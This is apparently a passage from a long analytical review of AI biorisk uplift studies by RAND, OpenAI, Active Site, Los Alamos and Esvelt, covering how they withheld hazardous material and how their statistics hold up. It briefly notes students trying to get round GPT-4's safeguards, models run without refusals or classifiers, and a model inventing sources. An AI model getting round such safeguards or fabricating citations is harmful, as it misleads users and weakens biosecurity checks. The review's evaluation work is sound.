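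Despite these omissions, RAND published its full tables of scores, which are more useful to a sceptical reader than the excerpts. Readers can use them to repeat the statistical test and question RAND's estimate of the sample it needed. They can also find a small error. For the novice team with LLM B, the notes to the tables give component scores of 3.00 and 1.25, which imply a viability of 1.94, but the table of viability scores has 1.25. This does not affect the headline result, because the team was not one of the main twelve. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* says that studies in this field are often limited in their "methodological maturity and transparency", but RAND did better than that, at least in reporting its numbers.

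### "Already online"

The final report contains four examples of troubling output, including the two from the October newsletter. The four examples concern the choice and spread of an agent, its production, its delivery and acquisition, and the evasion of restrictions. Mouton and colleagues call these outputs "unfortunate" and reserve "harmful" for outputs that could substantially increase the risk from a malicious actor. They report finding no harmful outputs, because the unfortunate ones "generally mirror information readily available online".

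The scores offer some independent support for this. Every team had the same time limit, so if a model had supplied something decisive, or just saved a lot of searching, the teams with models should have written better plans. The study detected no such improvement. One team with LLM A told RAND that the model "just saves time", while a team with LLM B thought that checking its answers might cancel out the benefit.

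The direct evidence is weaker. The notes cite general public information on the subject for two of the examples, a set of search results for a third, and nothing for the fourth. Showing that a subject is discussed in public is much easier than showing that a particular answer adds nothing to the discussion. An answer could add something even if every fact in it is public, because a model might select the relevant facts from a dozen sources, put them in order and adapt them to the user's circumstances.

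Readers also can't use the published excerpts to test the claim that the models' answers have public equivalents. RAND selected four passages from the logs of eleven teams and describes them as among the more problematic, but to avoid helping attackers it would have had to leave out anything that seemed truly dangerous. Readers therefore can't tell whether these are the worst answers the models gave or the worst RAND was willing to publish, so finding them harmless would be weak evidence about the rest. The passages were also cut, which probably removed the most specific material, since answers usually become more specific as they go on. Readers can't check the missing text against public sources.

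Equal scores do not show that the teams had equal information, since a team can know more and still write a bad plan. RAND could have run a better test by privately listing the important pieces of information in the model logs and counting how many of them the four internet-only control teams had found for themselves. It could then have published only the count.

Information described as "online" can also take very different amounts of effort to find. Lentzos and colleagues argue that much, if not all, of what chatbots reveal is already available to anyone with above-average search skills. Roughly half the population lacks such skills. They also quote OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4, which identified a key risk that the model could produce public but "difficult-to-find information" and so shorten a user's research. Mouton and colleagues partly allow for this by defining an advantage as useful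 information that is not otherwise "readily accessible". But what is readily accessible depends on who is looking, and the players in their exercise were professional researchers.

Reprinting the excerpts could create an attention hazard even if every word were easy to find. RAND added to this hazard by presenting the passages as some of the most troubling its experts had seen. It also explained a technical mistake by the model in one answer, which helps readers judge the model but could help an attacker avoid the same mistake.

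The four short, incomplete passages probably posed little risk, and they gave officials concrete examples of a troubling answer. But they added almost nothing to the final result, which depends on the scores. RAND could have replaced them in January with a sentence on the categories of advice that the models gave. That wasn't possible in October, when the examples were nearly all the evidence it had, but RAND could have avoided the problem by waiting three months for the scores.

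## OpenAI's randomised trial with GPT-4

RAND's null result left open whether a larger study, or a model that did not refuse, would have produced a different result. OpenAI tried both in a trial published on 31 January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The paper reports scores from 100 participants and names the model they used, GPT-4. OpenAI withheld most of the tasks and answers but released the scores, and critics soon used them to argue that the result was more worrying than OpenAI had made it sound.

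### A hundred participants and five tasks

OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test to detect when a model gave people much better access to dangerous biological information than the internet already did. It recruited 50 experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to an internet-only control and gave the other half both the internet and GPT-4, making four arms of 25 people, all working alone.

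Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had supplied some of RAND's players, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage in OpenAI's breakdown of how a biological threat is created: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Participants did all five in random order, giving written answers and doing no laboratory work. A Gryphon expert scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used the model. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

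On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. Completeness scores were also higher with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 points for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. GPT-4 had no clear effect on innovation, speed or perceived difficulty.

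The experts' accuracy seems to have improved over three times as much as the students', but the two groups used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and OpenAI noticed that they spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its safeguards. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger improvement could therefore be due to their knowledge, the missing safeguards or both.

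OpenAI removed this ambiguity in a later test, described in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version of GPT-4o that did not refuse requests. The system card gives the pass rates in a chart.

### What OpenAI withheld and what it printed

OpenAI withheld the task list and the rubrics, citing information hazards for both. It also withheld the participants' answers and nearly all of the model's output. The confidentiality training gives a fuller account of the reasoning: participants were warned that what they produced could help an adversary carry out an attack, even if it came entirely from open sources. RAND had been more willing to treat information already online as harmless.

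OpenAI printed one sample task, from the acquisition stage, with an example criterion for each of the three expert scores, which it said was to illustrate the method. The task names a real agent, and the criteria are somewhat more specific than an illustration needs. The criteria probably add little to what a capable attacker would know, but McCaslin and colleagues later listed acquisition among the subjects that could pose a security risk. An invented task with invented criteria would have explained the scoring equally well. OpenAI also hoped to repeat the test, and printing a real task makes that task less useful because future participants could prepare for it.

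OpenAI also showed one answer from the research-only model, captioned as redacted, with grey bars over part of the text. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* reproduced the image. Like the cut-off answers in Gopal and colleagues' study, the image shows that the model would help, but not how good its help was. OpenAI's written description of the model is more informative than the image and no more dangerous. In one example the research-only version listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10, and it cited web sources more readily, some of which it had invented.

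The scores were the most useful thing OpenAI released. It published charts for each task and group, the number of people who reached certain scores, and downloadable data. It also gave the exact version of the standard model, which RAND had not done. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews public tests of AI on harmful tasks. It lists nine results and marks only OpenAI's as having data available.

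OpenAI also names the two stages at which students with GPT-4 matched experts without it. The scores would be a poor guide for an attacker who wanted to know which stages of a real project GPT-4 would make easier, because each stage had only one task and each task concerned a different agent.

### How the precautions changed the experiment

Information hazards limited what OpenAI could test as well as what it could publish. Its participants would spend several hours learning about biological threats, some of them with a model that would answer any question.

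Gryphon and OpenAI based each task on a different agent and process so that nobody could combine the five answers into a plan for one weapon. This guarded against malicious participants, but it also meant that the trial could not measure whether GPT-4 helps people connect the stages. RAND's teams, by contrast, had to write a complete plan. A model might help only modestly with five separate questions but help more with noticing that the answer to one rules out the answer to another, or the reverse could be true.

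OpenAI accepted as participants only US citizens and permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check. They signed confidentiality agreements and received training on dual-use research. The experts worked at a secure site, where staff took their phones and a proctor watched their screens. OpenAI made the models available only during the experiment, over an encrypted connection.

This kind of selection can make participants unlike the people of concern. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of studies that admit only people with security clearances, who may know far more than many attackers would. OpenAI did not require clearances, but it concedes that its students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than it had intended. It attributes this to how it recruited them.

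For security reasons, each participant had a single supervised session of up to five hours, whereas RAND's players had up to 80 hours each. Only two of the 100 participants failed to finish, and the median participant needed about three hours, so the limit stopped few people from answering. It is harder to know which way the limit biased the comparison, because a real attacker would have weeks both to correct a model's mistakes and to find the same information without a model.

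The security rules also barred tools such as web browsing and data analysis within GPT-4, which OpenAI admits could have made the model noticeably more useful. The Decoder therefore considered the results preliminary at best. The lack of tools and the students' use of the standard model probably reduced the measured uplift.

### The price of a small sample

OpenAI limited the trial to 100 people partly to save money and time, and partly because every participant would learn something about biological threats. It wanted to repeat the test on later models with new people each time, and it expected other developers to run similar tests. So it tried to keep the total number of people exposed as low as possible without spoiling the study. That total includes the control groups, since they researched the same tasks with a search engine.

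The cost of this decision is easy to estimate. Suppose researchers compare two groups of n people with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The smallest difference they can expect to detect, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average), is about

2.80 × √(2/n).

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% level, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance. For a trial with four arms, as OpenAI's had, the formula gives these figures:

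| People in each arm | People exposed | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 0.79 standard deviations |
| 50 | 200 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.28 |

This illustration differs from OpenAI's own test, which was one-sided and used a stricter threshold. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many people, so exposure rises quickly.

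If we assume the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial with 25 people in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 1.6 points. It would have about a one in three chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points, compared with nearly nine in ten for a trial with 100 in each arm. Detecting the students' gain of 0.25 points with 80% power would take about a thousand students in each arm, too many for a trial meant to limit exposure.

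OpenAI acknowledges that it could detect only very large effects with its sample. That is a serious limitation for a tripwire, which is meant to warn before the effect is large. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and they want studies to have 95% power instead of the customary 80%. By the same arithmetic, 95% power to detect a difference of 0.40 standard deviations would take about 163 people in each arm, or roughly 650 in all.

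Money may not have been the main obstacle to recruiting more participants. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, so each earned at most $500 for a full session. Adding 150 experts, which would have brought each expert arm to 100 participants, would have cost about $75,000 in pay, plus a good deal more for secure premises, software and grading.

OpenAI's other precautions also weaken the argument from exposure. The company had vetted its participants, bound them to confidentiality and given them tasks that, even combined, would not produce a weapon. Each additional participant therefore posed less risk than they would have without these precautions, and OpenAI could arguably have recruited more of them. It does not estimate the risk from one more participant or compare it with the risk of missing a real effect.

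*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial by Amazon, in which 527 red teams planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Unlike OpenAI, Amazon had each team plan most of an attack with one given agent, so it showed each participant more of a complete plan, and it exposed more people than OpenAI did. If Amazon had divided the teams evenly among the four kinds of weapon and three experimental groups, each group would still have had only about 44 teams for each kind.

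### The argument over the correction

OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, for five tasks, in two groups, which makes up to 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, testing all 50 at the 5% level would produce two or three "significant" results by chance, on average. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with 50, each result would have to meet a threshold of 0.1%.

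OpenAI does not state the exact threshold it used, but a threshold of 0.1% would have made the trial much less sensitive. With 25 people in each arm, even a one-sided test at that threshold would have 80% power only for differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The strict correction increased the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect, which was already large because the sample was small.

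In a footnote, OpenAI says the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons. OpenAI does not specify there whether this applies to the experts, the students or everyone together. The Verge took it to mean all participants, in a passage quoted in the blog post *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*.

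The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus centred a February 2024 critique on this footnote. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test on the combined scores. Marcus thought the company had underreported the risk, probably through an honest mistake.

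He is right about the main question. The five accuracy scores all measure much the same thing, and averaging them reduces the effect of luck on any single task, so a test of the total is simpler and more sensitive. The correction is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument, elsewhere in the publication, that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives when assessing a model's risk.

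Some caution still makes sense because OpenAI does not report having chosen total accuracy as its main measure in advance, and a researcher who can pick among five measures after seeing the results can often find one that looks impressive. A reasonable compromise would have been to announce total accuracy as the main measure, test it once for experts and once for students, and require each result to be significant at the 2.5% level. Announcing this plan would not have revealed anything about the tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend leniency with corrections in this field and ask researchers to report results both with and without them, along with each effect's size and margin of error.

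Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He points out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to five coins all landing heads, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the results are not independent the way coin tosses are. If the random draw put slightly better researchers in the GPT-4 arm, they would tend to do better on all five tasks.

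Marcus also notes that on the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and suggests that this could mean experts were four times more likely to succeed with the model. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. The ratio is alarming, but it rests on very few people, and OpenAI found nothing significant when it tested for the same kind of difference. Marcus's proposal for a larger trial with experts and a single test specified in advance is more convincing than the ratio.

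Marcus also complained that OpenAI had reported neither its p-value nor the test it had used. The appendix does name the tests, one-sided t-tests and an alternative that assumes less about how the data are distributed, and it includes p-values for the analysis of high scores. But the most important footnote gives no p-value, so readers have to calculate it from the data.

Walsh summarises the dispute by saying the results would have been significant without the correction. That is a little too broad, since the claim in the footnote covers only total accuracy. He also suggests that OpenAI, like RAND, may have overstated its main conclusion, because the trial measured only access to information.

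### "At most a mild uplift"

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The phrase "at most" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant test cannot establish. With 25 people in each arm, a 95% confidence interval extends more than half a standard deviation above the observed difference, so the true effect could be considerably larger than the measured one. For such claims, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers first decide how large an uplift would be worrying and then check whether the data rule out an uplift of that size.

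OpenAI could not easily have done this, because it did not know how large an uplift would be worrying. It used 8 out of 10 as a threshold for concern but admitted that nobody had established how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as the score with AI divided by the score without it. They calculate a ratio of 1.15 for this trial and mention 5 as an example of a ratio that would matter for safety. That example would not suit OpenAI's 10-point scale, because a group can score five times the control group's average only if that average is 2 or less.

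OpenAI expresses more concern in its publication's discussion than in the summary. The discussion interprets the results as a sign that the research-only model may increase experts' access to information about biological threats, and says that future systems could be of sizable benefit to malicious actors. News coverage mostly followed the summary. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the result good news, "sort of". *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* went further and called the additional risk negligible. Among later scientific reviews, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites the trial as part of the limited evidence for substantial uplift from general-purpose models. That fairly describes what the early trials found, provided readers know that those trials had little ability to detect uplift.

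Developers' reports still contain the same inference from a small sample. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared novices' plans for a biological threat with help from Beam, Reflection's model, and from a rival model. It concludes that neither model offers material uplift, while acknowledging that the result is not statistically significant and that the sample was small with a significant outlier. These limitations are reasons to leave the question of uplift open.

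Whatever the trial established about GPT-4 also becomes less relevant as models improve. By June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk classification for biology under its own safety framework.

### What critics could not check

Marcus never saw the four hidden tasks, but his main objection did not depend on them. He could use the published scores to compare the groups and count the experts who passed the threshold. Anyone with the data can repeat the disputed test, apply a milder correction or choose another threshold. OpenAI's redactions worked well in this respect, because people could argue over the statistics without hazardous information.

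Readers can learn much less from the scores about what a point of accuracy means in practice. An extra 0.88 points could represent a step that makes a procedure work or a detail that a competent biologist would have supplied anyway. On two of the tasks, students with GPT-4 did as well as experts without it. The model may have made up for years of training, or the tasks may have rewarded patient searching and made little use of a PhD. A biologist who saw the tasks might be able to tell which explanation is right.

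The scoring rule raises a similar problem. Under the accuracy rubric, a participant who missed a preliminary step received no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. OpenAI argues that a failure at the start would ruin everything after it. But Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake and got the rest right would score much like someone who knew nothing. A model that improved people's knowledge of the later steps might therefore barely change the average score. Readers could have checked whether this happened if OpenAI had published how many participants passed each step, identifying the steps by number instead of describing them.

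OpenAI suspected that GPT-4's users may have scored higher on completeness only because chatbots write at length, while people with a search engine don't record everything they find. Readers also cannot check this, because they would need to read the answers. Graders might even have been able to tell from long, chatbot-like answers who had used the model, despite the blind marking.

Hiding the tasks can also lead careful readers into mistakes. Walsh writes that the experiment used a single threat scenario and doubts that it represents others, but according to OpenAI, each task concerned a different agent and process. The one sample task that OpenAI printed may have suggested that all five shared a scenario. OpenAI included a sentence in the methods section on how the tasks differed in general terms, but a list of the kinds of agent and procedure would have been harder to overlook. McCaslin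 and colleagues want evaluators to disclose as much about the design of uplift tasks as information hazards allow.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study too small to produce a significant result, recommends that future work focus less on statistical significance and more on how models help. This would be difficult for outsiders to study in OpenAI's trial. The company published how many messages participants sent and how many web pages they opened, and it found that GPT-4 replaced some of their searching. But to learn which answers helped and which misled, an outsider would need both the conversations and the tasks, which together are the most hazardous records the trial produced.

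Walsh adds that companies that pay for their own studies will face suspicion of a conflict of interest, while independent researchers often cannot get modified models such as the version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. In this trial, OpenAI supplied that model and decided what to publish. Gryphon wrote the tasks and rubrics, trained the participants and provided the first grader, so most of the few people who could judge the hidden material had helped to produce it.

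## Trials built so that little needs withholding

OpenAI withheld most of its tasks in 2024 because each one concerned a real biological threat. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a stand-in task, which is harmless but needs skills similar to those of a dangerous one. Suppose they want to know whether a chatbot could teach a novice to prepare pufferfish, which can kill the diner if the cook leaves in the wrong organs. They could have it teach novices to fillet flounder instead, and publish every instruction, conversation and result. Readers would learn a good deal about the novices' knife skills, but they would have to accept that success with flounder predicts success with pufferfish, even though no novice had to find a poisonous organ.

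Stand-ins also let researchers test novices' laboratory skills, which they could not responsibly test with the real agent. Participants in the MIT, RAND and OpenAI studies only asked questions and wrote answers.

### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, over 39 four-hour sessions. The 76 people in the control group could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges.

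The researchers told participants what to produce but not how. Participants had to find their own protocols and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together they imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus in the trial was harmless and could not replicate by itself.

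| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

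In the main result, four people in the model group and five in the control group completed the core sequence, so two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80% chance would have required roughly 320 people in each group.

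They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. From this they estimated that access to language models would make novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this range.) This makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is compatible with no effect or with more than a doubling. The group with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers divided the last four tasks into. These 21 results are not independent, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

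The clearest benefit was in growing cells. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 63% of the control group (p = 0.025). But the researchers made several comparisons and, unlike OpenAI, did not correct for multiple testing.

### What Active Site released and who approved it

Because the tasks were harmless, Hong and colleagues could publish the kind of material OpenAI had withheld. They describe every task, the exact pass marks and the 22 steps, and report how many people reached each step. The preregistration, analysis plan and statistical code are also public.

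This level of detail helps readers resolve small discrepancies. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the nonprofit Active Site's own summary, reports that the model group did better at 16 of 17 steps, not 21 of 22. The published list suggests that the summary counts only the three core tasks, which have 17 steps between them, and leaves out the five steps of the RNA task. Readers can also see that the researchers cut the pass mark for producing a virus to a fifth of the original after the trial had ended. The researchers explain that they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original mark, and that they made the change before anyone analysing the data knew who had used a model. That seems a fair reason, and critics can judge it because the change is on record.

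Hong and colleagues do not list the participants' conversations with the models or their laboratory notebooks among the study's public materials. They give averages instead, such as 23 prompts per person per day, and report that the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials. They do not explain why they withheld the transcripts. Privacy may be part of the reason, since the study's software recorded what people did on their computers.

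An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work in advance. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security then assessed the risks of publishing the study and "authorized publication". This board had a stronger role than the NSABB, which could only make recommendations in the influenza dispute. Hong and colleagues name the board's members but do not report whether it asked for any cuts. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. A developer might prefer reassuring results to be published, so it would have been better to keep the industry's representative out of the decision, or at least to publish the board's reasons.

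### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

In December 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, published every participant's result from a smaller trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the web, and the other five could use only the web. The work took three days and each person had two attempts, with an expert available to help anyone who got stuck.

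Four of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with three of the five without it. A laboratory test then found proinsulin in the samples of three people with ChatGPT and two without. If ChatGPT made no difference, the group with it would still be at least one person ahead on each measure half the time by chance.

The researchers present the study only as a pilot. They emphasise the completion rates (80% and 60%), but their methods section defines success as finding proinsulin, and by that definition the rates are 60% and 40%. They also write that one more member of the control group succeeded on the second attempt, but their table shows two, the number needed to reach their total of three. Neither slip changes the conclusion, and readers can correct both because the table lists each volunteer's result for each day. Publishing such a table for a real weapons task might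 show where novices fail and what helps them succeed.

The paper also names the materials, the equipment and the settings of the final test, so another laboratory could repeat most of the work. It does not include the volunteers' conversations with ChatGPT. A human-subjects review board approved the protocol before recruitment, but the researchers mention no separate review of the risks of publication. The volunteers' task was a routine exercise in making a medically useful protein, so such a review would have had little to consider.

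Romero-Severson and colleagues set out five requirements for a good stand-in task. It should be safe enough that no likely mistake produces anything hazardous. Very few people in the control group should be able to finish it, a requirement they call resolution, because otherwise a model has little room to help. The task should also represent something a plausible attacker would do, divide into parts that people can attempt separately, and have results that do not depend on an observer's opinion.

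Their own task failed the second requirement because most of the control group finished it, though with some expert help. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, so few people in either group finished the core sequence that the trial could not measure a moderate difference. Researchers may therefore learn whether a stand-in task is suitably difficult only by running the trial, and the Los Alamos team expects that finding a good one will take an immense investment.

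The team's observations may prove more useful than the scores. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers suggest that developers might limit misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. It is doubtful that this would be worth the inconvenience to honest users, but outsiders can debate the idea because the team did not have to withhold the mistake that prompted it.

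### Testing a hazard just before its publication

Kevin Esvelt found another way to avoid redaction. He co-wrote a 299-page technical report, due out on 12 December 2024, on a hypothetical kind of synthetic organism that might cause a catastrophe if somebody made and released it. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes how he used the time before publication to find out whether language models could help biologists work out the danger for themselves.

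He gave twelve people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would follow from the organism's release. None of them knew of the report. Ten could use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web, and two only the web. Esvelt then questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, himself, while trying not to give away the answers. The rubric, which he based on the technical report, gave these scores out of 100:

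| Who asked the questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet and the web | 28 (average) |
| Two biologists with the web only | 43 (average) |
| Esvelt with Sonnet | 80 |
| Esvelt with Haiku | 5 |

A magazine article from 2010, which he graded in the same way to represent what was already public, scored 36.

The test was valid because the report was still secret during the experiment, so the models could not have learned its conclusions in training and the biologists could not look them up. The report had been public for three months when Esvelt released his paper in March 2025, so he could publish the questions, the full rubric, both models' answers and extracts from what the participants wrote. OpenAI's approach would have meant withholding nearly all of that material.

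Timing removed most of the data hazard but perhaps not all of the attention hazard, because a rubric that condenses a long report into a few pages of points worth knowing is easier to use than the report. Esvelt does not discuss this possibility. There was also some risk before publication because he had to tell twelve people and a commercial chatbot which organism interested him, though not what he had concluded about it.

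A researcher can use this method only once for each hazard. Newer models' training data may include the technical report, and perhaps the rubric too, so a high score would no longer be evidence that they had reasoned their way to the answer. The method also requires a secret that its owners are about to publish anyway. Esvelt writes that almost no test cases demand world-class expertise, have clear criteria and are also safe to disclose. For continued testing, he proposes that biologists with private concerns either question new models in secure settings or train other models to recognise a particular private threat in transcripts. Both proposals would require the researchers to withhold the subject of the test for as long as it remained dangerous.

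The groups were too small for a meaningful comparison. With only two people in the control group, a standard two-sided ranking test could have shown a significant advantage for the model group only if all ten of its members had outscored both controls. Esvelt concludes that Sonnet "clearly failed" to help biologists who did not already know of the threat. But even if none of the ten identified it, the true success rate could be as high as about one in four. A determined group with more than an hour might do better still.

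Esvelt's own conversation with Sonnet is more informative than the group averages because a single success can show that something is possible. It shows that the model could produce most of the reasoning when a person who knew the answer kept asking it to reconsider. It is less certain how much credit the model deserves, since Esvelt concedes that he may have leaked hints and cannot be sure he helped both models equally. Copies of Sonnet also graded the answers and may have favoured Sonnet's own style. Outsiders could check for this bias by having biologists apply the published rubric to the two published answers.

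Based on these results, Esvelt proposes four stages that models might pass through: unable to explain a new threat at all, able to explain it to an expert who already knows of it, able to reveal it to an expert who does not, and able to reveal it to anyone. He places Haiku in the first stage and Sonnet in the second. The stages reasonably describe two models and one hazard, and he calls the experiment a case study, but a warning system based on them would need many more undisclosed threats to test models against.

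### What harmless tasks leave out

One possible objection to stand-in tasks is that they omit the parts of an attack that are hardest to get right. Gupta and colleagues, who ran Amazon's attack-planning trial, divide a biological attack into eight stages, from choosing a type of weapon to the attackers' own protection. Active Site tested part of one stage, production. It supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA task and used a virus that is easier to make than influenza. For safety, it also chose materials that did not fit together across the separate tasks, so nobody had to complete a project from beginning to end. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete such a project.

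Researchers could easily narrow some of these gaps by asking people to combine the harmless steps into one project, or by giving them an empty room and a budget for equipment. Using a harmless stand-in makes a study of skill publishable, but it may not make a study of acquisition safe to publish in full. A participant ordering something harmless could still discover a real weakness in a supplier's checks, which the researchers would have to withhold.

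The substitution could bias the results in either direction. Routine laboratory work is well documented, and both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A dangerous procedure might have fewer videos, which would leave the control group worse off and make a model's help more valuable. But the models might also have less information about it, or refuse to discuss it. The trial tested models without safety classifiers, so it shows little about how well a released product would resist misuse.

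The step from the stand-in to the real danger is thus a matter of judgement, and forecasters have tried to quantify it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently thought much of the difficulty lay outside the laboratory tasks. Their estimate deserves caution, because experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of Active Site's control group and 27% of its model group to finish the core sequence, well above the actual rates.

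### Repeating the work with newer models

The main reply to this objection is that an imperfect test can still reveal change if researchers repeat it in the same form. If 7% of novices complete the core sequence with the web in 2025 and 25% complete it with new models in 2027, the rise would be worrying even if nobody knew exactly how the sequence related to a weapon. Another team could try to repeat the test with Active Site's published tasks and pass marks, but not with OpenAI's hidden ones. The team would need a new control group, since the web and people's experience with chatbots will also have changed.

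In an essay for the AI evaluator METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site study, proposes running such trials about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, and he notes that adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are there. He accepts that the study directly addressed only one kind of threat, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what models would do in real use. He therefore wants the methods to be transparent.

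Six months is still slow, since companies released four leading models while Active Site's trial was running. The Los Alamos team considers it impractical to run a laboratory trial for every release. It recommends using large trials to find where models help, then writing tests for those points that researchers can give to any new model.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND studied the transcripts from Active Site's trial. It reports that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. For example, a 2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

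This makes the trial less reassuring. In May 2026 the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* cited the study as a sign that models still needed to improve as laboratory assistants, and quoted the study's co-author Joe Torres on answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". If wrong answers largely explain the result, it may not hold for models that make fewer mistakes. But better advice might not produce better results at the bench, and only another trial with people could measure how much it helps.

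The new analysis also shows that outside researchers could use the transcripts that Active Site had not made public, although these researchers had some connection to the study. Hong and colleagues thank staff of SecureBio and RAND for help with its design and operation, and they also name Nelly Mak and Jon Sanders, who co-wrote the new analysis, in the acknowledgements.

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and contrasts it with the larger uplift in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study. Novices in that study were about 3.4 times as accurate with models as without them, while Active Site estimated a 1.4-fold uplift.

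The trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* used 2026 models but involved only written work. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

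## Question sets for testing biological knowledge

Researchers can reuse written questions much more easily than a laboratory trial like Active Site's, because they can give the same set to every new model and mark the answers automatically. Developers often cite the scores when they assess risk, but the owners of many sets keep the questions secret, so readers see little more than a percentage.

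### Two reasons for secrecy

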